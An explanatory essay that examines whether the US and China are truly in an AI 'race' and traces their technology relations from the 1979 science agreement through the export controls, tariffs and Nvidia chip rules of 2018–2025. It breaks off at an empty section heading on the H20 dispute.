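# The United States and China as rivals in an AI race: technology competition since 1979 and the debate over the race model

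## What it would mean for two countries to race

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials, companies and researchers describe them as rivals in a race to build its most advanced forms. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, opens with the line "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), the host played a clip of Burgum's remark and asked the guests whether "race" was the right word. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said it was not, because the idea "flattens everything and oversimplifies the dynamic". Another view is that the two countries are rivals who must keep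 dealing with each other. Its supporters can point to the Washington summit of September 2026, where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on further work through a joint Board of Trade, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as what the Chinese government wants or how far ahead American companies are. But much of it arises because people mean different things by "race", so it helps to specify what calling the competition a race implies.

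### The basic terms

AI means computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thinking, such as writing software or translating a text. Developers mostly train these systems rather than write out rules for them. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or "weights", until the model does well on many examples. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), deep learning, which has dominated the field for at least a decade, turns ever larger amounts of data and computing power into steadily better performance.

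Compute is the computing capacity, mostly advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Training a leading model takes so many calculations that developers spread them over thousands of chips. A company with fewer or slower chips has to train a smaller model, wait longer, or find a method that gets more out of each calculation. Chan told Brookings that Chinese companies are in this position because of American limits on chip sales, and that the companies have responded by linking weaker chips in larger numbers and making their models more efficient. The technology analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. Running a finished model also takes chips, though less advanced ones may be good enough.

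Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Rendall and colleagues define it as matching the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to match them in every cognitive domain. That is a large difference if AGI is supposed to be the finish line of a race. R. David Edelman of MIT, the other guest on the Brookings podcast, doubted that anyone would get "some big memo" on the day AGI arrived, and said one could argue that some form of it already exists.

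Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Since September 2026, the official meaning has been broader. After the Washington summit, the White House said the two governments had agreed to refer to AI in general as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they set up is therefore about AI in general, and its name is not evidence that Beijing has made superintelligence its goal.

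An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Edelman compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The restaurant can turn a customer away, and some European governments worry about depending on American companies for that reason. (The comparison is a little generous, since many developers who release a model's weights do not release the data they trained it on.)

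Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, public services and the armed forces, and it strengthens the country where it happens. A country with the third-best AI model could use it in every factory while the country with the best model makes little use of its own. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, use "diffusion" to mean the leaking of know-how from one developer to another, which strengthens a country's rival.

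### Races, arms races and strategic competition

A race has a finish line, and it matters who gets there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor races to AGI if it makes decisions about AI development mainly to speed up and reach AGI before anyone else. They add that a race needs a clearly defined end state, and that "there is no GDP race". Governments compare growth figures every year, but growth has no end point. For AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose a decisive strategic advantage as the end state, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If AI cannot give anyone such an advantage, they do not count the contest as a race to AGI, because the loser can catch up later. The American plan compares the AI contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no moment like the planting of a flag on the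 Moon, which ended the space race.

In an arms race, each side adds to its weapons in response to the other. James Lewis, in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, traces the idea to the naval rivalry between Britain and other European powers in the late nineteenth century. It returned with German rearmament in the 1930s and with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Each time, observers could see who was ahead by counting battleships or missiles, which they cannot easily do with AI. An arms race also needs no finish line, since two navies can match each other ship for ship for decades and end with about the same relative strength as when they began.

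*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, mainly because AI has uses across the economy. They accept that an arms race in military AI could take place within the wider contest. Burgum's phrase conflates the two. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) opens with "There is no AI arms race" and then warns that belief in one could lead rivals to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems.

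Strategic competition is the policy term for long-term rivalry over power, technology and influence, with no single finish line. The think tank CNAS (2025) comes close to this idea when it calls AI "a long-term, society-wide effort" without a clear endpoint. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, allows for a sprint to build the most advanced systems but places it within a marathon for net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country could therefore win the sprint and still end up with smaller net benefits than its rival. The choice of term also affects how worrying a given gap should be, because a six-month delay may lose a country a race, but in a strategic competition it is one of many factors, alongside factories, alliances and electricity.

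### Four assumptions

In the race model, each country acts as a single player, both seek the same prize, each gains from getting it first, and each speeds up because the other does. Any of these four assumptions could be false while the others hold.

| Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| There are two players, and each acts as one | Companies compete mainly with other companies at home; a government holds back its own developers for unrelated reasons; a third country reaches the front |
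| They seek the same prize | One government puts its money, chips and attention into a different goal, and would still do so if it could afford both |
| There is a gain from being first | The follower keeps matching the leader within months, and the leader has gained nothing lasting in the meantime |
| Each speeds up because the other does | Spending and policy follow domestic causes, and do not change when the rival advances or slows down |

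No country is literally a single player, so the first assumption depends on whether a country's government and companies act together closely enough. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI in practice as a contest among companies, most of them American. In China, AI companies want the best chips they can get, but Freedom Frequency reports that the government restricts their purchases from the American company Nvidia because it wants them to buy domestic chips. The government therefore appears to be slowing its own country's companies. A defender of the race model could answer that it is accepting slower progress now in order to move faster later, and the restriction alone does not show which interpretation is right.

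The two countries may not be pursuing the same prize. Chan's summary, from Brookings, is that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously and mainly want it in manufacturing, health care and government services. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But a country short of chips might emphasize factories because it lacks the resources to pursue more. For this reason, the question in the table is what a government would do if it had the resources for both goals. Governments and companies within one country may also want different things, and some Chinese founders do talk about AGI.

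A lead in a technology does not necessarily bring a first-mover advantage, the extra gain from developing it before the rival does. Wang puts the leading American companies six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Whether they gain such an advantage depends on what they can do in those months that the Chinese companies cannot later undo or copy. That may be very little for an ordinary software product, but six months could be an enormous head start if AI systems had begun to improve themselves quickly.

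The last assumption is probably the hardest to check. Two countries can speed up together without reacting to each other, because a new technical result or a fall in the cost of computing would push both along. Distinguishing this from a reaction to a rival takes evidence about timing, the reasons officials gave in private, and ideally what one side did when the other slowed down. Public statements are weak evidence. Edelman thinks race talk in the United States serves largely to justify policies after the fact, but that a race is more deeply built into Chinese politics and economics. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe a loop in which officials use claims about a race to authorise spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. A build-up that starts this way is real, but it does not show that the rival's conduct caused it.

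### Describing, predicting and advising

People who build models leave out details on purpose. "China wants X" is not strictly true of a country with thousands of officials and dozens of AI companies, but it may still be a good enough summary for some questions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly reduce the choice between racing and holding back to a grid of numbers, in which winning is worth 4. They ask the reader to use the numbers only to rank the outcomes and to ignore their sizes.

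Hatz makes a similar point about comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. These comparisons can provide a vocabulary, or a warning about policies that failed, even if the two technologies are not much alike. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. So a critic of the race model has to show that something it leaves out would change the answer, not just that countries differ from runners.

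Which omissions matter depends on what the model is for. To describe the rivalry, its four assumptions must fit what the two countries do, while to predict events it must get them right and do better than other explanations. Rising American spending on data centres fits the race model, but it also fits ordinary competition among American companies for customers, so it does not favour either explanation. A better test is what American companies and agencies do after a Chinese advance or setback. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement would count heavily against the race model only if it slowed either side considerably, which it may not do.

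The race model is good advice if governments that act on it end up better off than they would have by acting on something else. It could describe the rivalry accurately and still be bad advice. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sums up the thinking behind Washington's strategy: the two countries are in a decisive race for AGI, whoever finishes first wins a permanent advantage, and the only rational course is to accelerate as hard as possible while denying China chips. The first two claims are descriptions and the third is advice, which someone could reject while accepting the descriptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do almost this in part of their paper, where they grant the main assumptions of those who favour racing and still argue that the risks of a race are too high. Conversely, an official who wrongly believes that Beijing is sprinting toward AGI may still be right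 to protect American laboratories from theft.

These uses are hard to keep apart, because advice can change the facts being described. If one government speeds up on the advice of the race model, the other may take this as a threat and speed up too (a security dilemma), and a description that was wrong at first becomes right. Arbel and Tokson call a belief that makes itself true in this way a "hyperstition". Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is already changing how policymakers, industries and the public in both countries understand the relationship. Claims about the race therefore need dates, since someone who denied there was a race in 2021 and someone who asserts there is one in 2026 could both be correct.

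### The three positions

Some hold that the United States and China are in a race, and that the first to reach the most powerful AI would gain a large advantage over the other. Others hold that the race model misdescribes what the two countries are doing, because at least one of its assumptions is false. A third group holds that the rivalry is real but that interdependence restrains it, since breaking off exchange would hurt both countries. This third view is compatible with all four assumptions, because none of them concerns what the two countries would lose by cutting each other off.

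## Technology relations from the 1979 science agreement to 2017

In 1979 the United States government set out to make China stronger in science and technology. In August 2017 it opened an investigation into whether China had used the resulting ties to take American technology unfairly. By then China had grown from a poor country with few working laboratories into a competitor, and the motives on both sides had changed several times. In the first decade, the United States mainly wanted to counter the Soviet Union.

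### The 1979 agreement

Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, and President Jimmy Carter signed the Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology in Washington on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. DeMarco (2024), in *From Collaboration to Controversy*, reconstructs the motives from American and German archives. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted a technologically strong China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. American officials also wanted to help US companies, which trailed European ones in the Chinese market, and expected that technicians who had trained with Americans would later buy American equipment. Some hoped for Chinese oil. Richard Atkinson, then head of the National Science Foundation, recalled, "We really believed that international science cooperation was just a good thing."

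Deng wanted to rebuild the economy and university system that the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976 had wrecked. China could bargain because it had other sources of help, having signed similar agreements with France and West Germany in 1978. Its leaders held back on scientific cooperation until Washington established diplomatic relations, because they wanted American concessions on Taiwan. On 1 January 1979 they sent the Americans a draft agreement that closely followed the French and West German texts. The Americans replied two days later, adding seven fields of work, from agriculture to space, and wording on intellectual property (ownership of inventions and know-how). The Chinese resisted this wording because, as they correctly said, Chinese law had no basis for it.

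American officials did not assume that the friendship would last. Brzezinski told Carter in 1978 that earlier Chinese enthusiasms for Western methods had ended in unrest and xenophobia, and that the United States had only a "window". At House hearings in 1979 Allen Ertel, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked whether aid to China would one day cause the trade, employment and defence problems that aid to Japan and Germany seemed to have caused. Benjamin Huberman of the White House science office estimated that the United States would be the "net beneficiary" of China's development for 10 to 20 years. Officials therefore foresaw a competitor, but according to DeMarco they thought this unavoidable, since China could learn from other countries if the United States refused.

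### What the agreement produced

The agreement sets general rules for cooperation, such as the presumption that results will be public, but does not require any particular project. An American agency and a Chinese one sign a protocol for their field, then add annexes or smaller agreements that can settle who pays and who owns the results. A National Academies list includes the Department of Energy's protocol on high-energy physics, signed on the same day as the agreement, and protocols on measurement standards and atmospheric science from May 1979. A joint commission of senior officials plans and coordinates the work. By 2024 there were about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Export controls still applied, and joint work on communications satellites or nuclear energy needed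 separate approval.

Much of the early work was closer to industrial training than to research. In 1984 American officials called a management school in Dalian the "flagship" of the cooperation so far. American scientists also helped Chinese colleagues design a particle collider in Beijing, which began running in 1988. By 1987 the White House science office had concluded that American agencies had underrated what they could learn from China and had paid more attention to Chinese priorities than to their own.

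The clearest gains were in health. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the cooperation with a decades-long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, and with influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. China's population gave American researchers patient groups they could not have assembled at home. But China did not always cooperate. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines, and says China cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan in 2019.

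It is harder to judge how the commercial gains were divided. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement that had brought no commercial benefit to the United States. The Quincy Institute's *Bridging the Divide* reports a later count of 1,020 American patents since 2010 with at least one inventor based in China and some American government funding. Neither count measures the patents' value, and the second is tiny compared with the roughly half a million patents filed in the United States in 2023 alone. The dispute was sharpest over the Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year joint effort begun in 2009 with more than 1,000 participants. Officials in both countries praised it, but some American companies said it had helped China gain an advantage in electric vehicles.

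According to *Trends in US-China Science and Technology Cooperation* (Suttmeier, 2014), a report for a congressional commission, for decades the United States used science mostly as a tool of diplomacy, while China used the relationship to build up its own capabilities. Suttmeier also found that the government programmes were a much smaller channel for technology than American universities and the business decisions of American companies. Ending the agreement would therefore have left the main channels open, which matters for later arguments about it.

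### Export controls before 2018

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods or technology may go to a given country or buyer. In 1979 China faced controls designed for communist states. The United States applied its own rules and worked through CoCom, a committee of Western governments that coordinated limits on high-technology exports. The main worry was dual-use technology, civilian goods that also have military uses. American officials feared that selling it to China would anger the Soviet Union, or that China would pass the goods on to a country such as Pakistan.

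DeMarco dates the first attempt at easing export controls to 1981, when Ronald Reagan's administration moved China to a less restricted category. In 1983 the administration placed China in the same export group as many friendly non-communist countries, and in 1985 CoCom simplified its reviews of sales to China. The United States also agreed to fit Chinese fighter aircraft with American radar and electronics, in a programme worth about $500 million. Both governments regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy, and a better-armed China tied down Soviet troops.

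This policy broke down in June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and military contacts. Congress then passed a law that barred exports of weapons, police equipment and satellites, and stopped further easing of export controls through CoCom. These sanctions were a punishment for repression and had little to do with technological competition, since China was still far behind. Two years later the Soviet Union collapsed, which removed the strategic reason for helping China modernize. The remaining reasons were mostly commercial, but they were strong enough that Bush and Bill Clinton both used a waiver in the law to let American satellites go to China for launch.

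Chinese rockets were cheap, so American satellite makers wanted to use them. In February 1996, one carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed soon after lift-off. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, helped review the failure, and Loral passed findings to the Chinese side without a licence. This raised security concerns because rockets that launch satellites have much in common with long-range missiles. Congress responded in 1998 by moving satellites back under the stricter rules for weapons.

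The Cox Report, released publicly in May 1999 by a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear warheads, and that Loral and Hughes had given Chinese engineers know-how useful for missiles. American intelligence agencies had been more cautious a month earlier. They thought spying had probably sped up China's weapons work but saw no resulting change in its deployed nuclear forces. The case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom many people linked to the affair, largely collapsed in 2000. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data, and the judge apologized for the nine months he had spent in detention. The episode nonetheless led Congress to see ordinary business contacts with China as a route for military technology.

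One drawback of the stricter satellite rules was that European manufacturers began to sell satellites they advertised as free of controlled American parts, some of which flew on Chinese rockets. Washington had less power to prevent such sales after CoCom closed in 1994, because its looser successor gave no member a veto over another's exports.

In the 2000s American policy was to allow technology sales to Chinese civilians but not to the Chinese military. A 2007 rule required licences for some otherwise uncontrolled goods if they were going to a military use, and let trusted civilian customers buy other goods with less paperwork. This approach works only if officials can tell civilian customers from military ones, which is difficult with computing. In 2015 the Commerce Department refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because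 it believed that Chinese institutions were using such machines for nuclear weapons work. A year later China unveiled a faster supercomputer with Chinese-designed processors. The refusal gave Chinese officials a concrete reason to distrust American supplies, but it did not cause the project, since Chinese engineers had been developing those processors for years.

### Joining the world economy

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade, on 11 December 2001. Clinton had argued that membership would open a huge market to American companies and encourage political freedom in China. Premier Zhu Rongji, who led the Chinese negotiations, saw outside rules as a way to force reform on inefficient state companies. China promised, among other things, that officials would not require foreign companies to transfer technology in order to get an investment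 approved.

Trade in goods between the two countries grew from about $2 billion in 1979 to about $121 billion in 2001 and $635 billion in 2017. In 2017, the United States imported almost four times as much from China as it exported there. Electronics companies in particular split their work, with design in the United States, advanced components from elsewhere in Asia, and final assembly in China.

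Research ties grew just as fast. About 350,000 Chinese students studied at American universities and colleges in the 2016–17 academic year. Far fewer Americans studied in China, where the Congressional Research Service cited a reported 469 American students by 2023. According to CSIS, Chinese scientists overtook British ones in 2015 as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American researchers. Suttmeier had put China ahead a year earlier, so the exact date depends on the count. Over the same decades, China rose from seventh in research spending in 1991 to second, behind the United States.

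These ties benefited both countries. Many Chinese scientists stayed in the United States and strengthened its laboratories, while others returned to China with skills they could not have learned there at the time.

### Indigenous innovation and Made in China 2025

Despite strong trade figures, Chinese leaders were not fully satisfied with this arrangement. In the mid-2000s, foreign-invested companies made more than four-fifths of China's high-technology exports. Chinese factories assembled the products, while foreign companies owned the patents and kept most of the profit. The government had offered foreign companies access to China's market in the hope of gaining technology, and many officials felt that China had received too little.

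The Chinese government responded with a fifteen-year science plan, published in February 2006, that made "indigenous innovation" a national goal. The term covered original inventions, new combinations of existing technology, and improvements on technology that China had imported and absorbed. By 2020, the plan aimed to spend 2.5 percent of national income on research and cut dependence on foreign technology to below 30 percent, among other targets. It also listed large state projects in fields such as advanced chips and passenger aircraft.

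Foreign companies objected most to the third meaning of the phrase, learning from imports. Most countries that caught up did so this way, but a foreign supplier could read the plan as a sign that its Chinese customers intended to copy and replace it. This worry grew more concrete in 2009, when Chinese ministries announced a list of "indigenous innovation products" that government buyers would favour. To qualify, a product needed intellectual property owned in China. After American and European protests, President Hu Jintao promised in January 2011 to separate innovation policy from government purchasing. The ministries withdrew key rules that year, but the goal of indigenous innovation did not change.

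The State Council issued Made in China 2025 in May 2015 to pursue the same goal in manufacturing. Wages were rising and China could no longer rely on cheap assembly, so the plan aimed to move Chinese industry into more valuable work. It named ten priority sectors, including robotics, new-energy vehicles and information technology, and set a target for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. Chips were a weakness, because China was spending more on imported chips than on imported oil. A state fund had begun investing in the chip industry in 2014, and Chinese buyers bid for foreign chip companies. Barack Obama blocked one such purchase in 2016, and Donald Trump blocked another in 2017. China issued a separate national plan for AI in 2017.

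In Washington, Made in China 2025 became the main evidence cited against Chinese industrial policy. The American government's March 2018 report on Chinese trade practices mentioned it 116 times (Ding and Dafoe 2021, *The Logic of Strategic Assets*). A plan to replace imports is not in itself a plan to lead the world in any field, but this one looked more threatening than earlier plans because China now had the money and engineers to carry it out, and because American companies led several of its ten sectors.

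### Complaints about forced transfer and theft

American officials used the term "forced technology transfer" for several practices. In some industries, such as car making, a foreign company could produce in China only through a joint venture with a Chinese partner, and the partner could ask for the company's designs as part of the deal. Licensing reviews sometimes required companies to show technical details to panels that included people from competing firms.

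*The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), on the specialist blog China IPR, explains that China's rules on technology imports also favoured the Chinese side. If an American company licensed a machine design to a Chinese manufacturer, the manufacturer owned any improvement it made. If someone else sued over the use of the design, the American company was liable. These rules were hard to reconcile with the 1979 agreement, which called for an equitable sharing of rights in joint work. The United States challenged the rules at the WTO in March 2018, and China revised them a year later.

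The Chinese government replied that no law compelled transfers and that companies had voluntarily traded technology for access to a large market. A 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council gives this some support. About a fifth of member companies reported a request to transfer technology, and the request came more often from a Chinese business partner than from the central government. But a bargain looks less voluntary when the state controls entry to the market and limits the choice of partners. A company might also gain from a deal that hurt its country, because it would collect the Chinese revenue while other American companies bore part of the harm from a new competitor.

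In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in industries such as steel and nuclear power. Xi Jinping and Obama agreed in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. Chinese intrusions declined for a time, although the decline began before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. By then many of these officials saw the joint ventures, company purchases and hacking as parts of one national effort. China's plans of 2006 and 2015 show a common aim but do not establish that Beijing directed each deal or theft.

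### The comparison with Japan

Ertel had raised the example of Japan in 1979. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in several fields, and a 1990 Pentagon list of twenty critical technologies included five groups of them in which Japan led. Ding and Dafoe examine how well Washington judged which technologies deserved protection during this period. They argue that a technology is "strategic" when it is important and companies or military services, left alone, would neglect effects that matter in rivalry with other states. This can happen because an early leader is hard to catch, because the benefits spread across the whole economy, or because a few foreign suppliers could cut a country off.

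By this standard, American officials made errors in both directions. A trade deficit in "high-tech" industries alarmed them, but the category for office and computing machines included cash registers and weighing scales. When analysts counted high-tech products instead, the $17 billion deficit for 1985–1988 became a $3.5 billion surplus. In 1986 Washington declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated export limits with Japan and other countries. The limits also held back new suppliers, in countries such as Italy and Spain, that had been reducing American dependence on Japan. Officials would have done better to focus on a few items that Japan dominated, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

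Meanwhile the Pentagon overlooked weaknesses in its supply. In 1988 it nearly lost its only source of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, because the American company that made the fibre was about to close. The fibre was not on anyone's list of advanced technologies. Officials had mostly asked how useful a technology was, and seldom whether it needed government help.

Ding and Dafoe use the case to illustrate their framework and do not claim that better lists would have changed the outcome. Japan's economic troubles in the 1990s weakened its machine-tool industry whatever Washington did. Japan was also an ally that relied on American troops for its defence, so Washington could press it hard on trade without expecting to fight it. With China, the same dependence on foreign parts carried a risk of being cut off in a war. Labelling whole industries strategic could still lead to the same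 mistakes, and several of Made in China 2025's ten sectors were as broad as "machine tools".

### How the science agreement narrowed

For most of its history, these disputes did not affect the 1979 agreement, and the two governments renewed it every five years with little controversy. They added rules on intellectual property in 1991. In 2016 and 2017, for the first time, they agreed only to short extensions while they negotiated new rules, and in 2018 the Trump administration signed a revised text for another five years. That year the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese spying that led to several failed prosecutions of researchers and to complaints of racial profiling. The department ended it in 2022. CSIS reports that the number of papers written jointly by American and Chinese scientists has fallen since 2018, while Chinese work with European scientists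 has continued to grow.

When the agreement came up for renewal in 2023, members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the State Department to let it expire because they feared that joint research was helping China's military. Supporters answered that China now had more to teach, and that the agreement gave American agencies Chinese data on earthquakes, weather and influenza. The governments extended it for six months in August 2023 and for another six in February 2024, then let it lapse on 27 August 2024. On 13 December they signed a five-year renewal, backdated to 27 August according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

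The new text covers only basic research between the two governments, whereas earlier versions also encouraged cooperation among universities. The State Department said the agreement would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. The United States obtained new rules on sharing data and on the safety of visiting scientists, including a clause against arbitrary detention and exit bans. China IPR calls the result "a narrow and weak bridge", though better than none.

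American restrictions on research ties have continued outside the agreement. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's best, to a list of institutions it considers a risk for unauthorized technology transfer. According to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), 88 of the 130 institutions on the list are Chinese, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. That October the Pentagon announced the results of its security audits of major American universities, which led to the end of more than 80 research collaborations, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026).

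## Chip controls, evasion and bargaining since 2018

The trade investigation that the United States opened in August 2017 ended in March 2018 with a finding against China. Donald Trump's first administration responded with tariffs and bans on supplying particular companies. In October 2022 Joe Biden's administration went much further, restricting a whole class of chips and the machines that make them. Since 2025 the second Trump administration has loosened some of these controls and tightened others, often as part of a trade bargain.

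### Tariffs, ZTE and Huawei

On 6 July 2018 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on Chinese goods worth about $34 billion a year, and China taxed the same value of American goods that day. American officials had chosen many of the products from the sectors in Made in China 2025. By early 2020 the tariffs covered about two-thirds of American imports from China. They were poorly suited to a dispute about technology, because tariffs raise the price of Chinese goods but do not stop Chinese companies from buying American know-how.

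The two governments signed a "phase one" agreement in January 2020. China promised not to press foreign companies to hand over technology, and to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that China bought none of the extra $200 billion. The agreement left most of the tariffs in place, and Biden kept them.

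Bans on supply had much faster effects. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, because it had broken a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. Trump then announced that he was working with Xi Jinping to get the company back into business, and the department lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. Chinese officials could conclude that an American cutoff could close a large company and that a president might lift the cutoff as part of a deal.

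In May 2019 the department put Huawei, a larger Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, citing alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. American officials also feared that Huawei's 5G equipment would give Beijing access to other countries' networks. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to anyone on the list, and officials usually refuse to grant one.

The first version of the ban covered goods made abroad only if American parts made up more than a quarter of their value, and the chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made to Huawei's designs fell below that share. In May 2020 the department closed this gap with a version of the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to foreign products made with American technology or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC now needed a licence to make Huawei's chips.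 In August 2020 an amendment extended the rule to chips that Huawei bought ready-made from other companies. Huawei's phone business collapsed, and it sold its budget brand, Honor, that November. In August 2023 Huawei returned with a phone whose advanced processor was made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that had been on the Entity List since December 2020.

### The October 2022 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad chip rules on 7 October 2022. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking behind them three weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chips. BIS gave military reasons for the rules, including China's use of advanced computing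 to design nuclear weapons.

The rules restricted a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was on computing speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. BIS set this limit at 4,800 and later named the measure total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large AI models, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. The second limit was on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It was set at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed. BIS wanted to restrict chips suited to working in large groups to train AI, without affecting the trade in phone and laptop chips.

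The controls applied only to chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could sell China a version that met only one. It slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second, left the computing speed unchanged, and called the result the A800. The H800 was a similar version of Nvidia's next chip, the H100. Slower links make training less efficient when thousands of chips work together, but engineers can partly compensate with better software.

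BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It also limited performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area, so that a designer could not split one large chip into several small ones that each stayed under the TPP limit. The revised rules applied to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, and to shipments to dozens of other countries through which chips might travel. BIS also added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that chip factories abroad then needed a licence to produce for them.

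| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Off limits from 2022, case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal until October 2023, case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Legal until October 2023, case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
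| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Off limits |

Controls on finished chips would soon lose most of their effect if China could make its own, so the 2022 rules also covered chipmaking. American suppliers needed a licence to send equipment to any Chinese factory that made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer generations), or memory chips beyond set limits. These limits were close to what the best Chinese manufacturers could already do, so BIS was trying to keep Chinese chipmaking at roughly its existing level.

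The most unusual rule required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence to help such factories, even if no American goods were involved. Within days American equipment makers withdrew engineers who had been installing and servicing machines in China. The Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking machines that the United States does not, agreed in 2023 to add their own restrictions. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, and added 140 more entities to its list.

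### The withdrawn worldwide rule

By late 2024 American officials worried that chips sold legally to other countries were ending up in Chinese hands. A week before Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen allies and partners would have been largely exempt. Buyers in other countries could have used an exception for small orders or applied for approval of a particular data centre (see Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Most of those countries would also have faced caps on the total computing power they could import.

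A worldwide rule appealed because smugglers could not simply move to the next country without controls. But it also rationed chips to partners such as India and Switzerland, and chip companies warned that these countries would buy from China once China had chips to sell. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of those controls. BIS promised a replacement rule "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, but issued none for eighteen months.

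### The H20 dispute and the H200 decision

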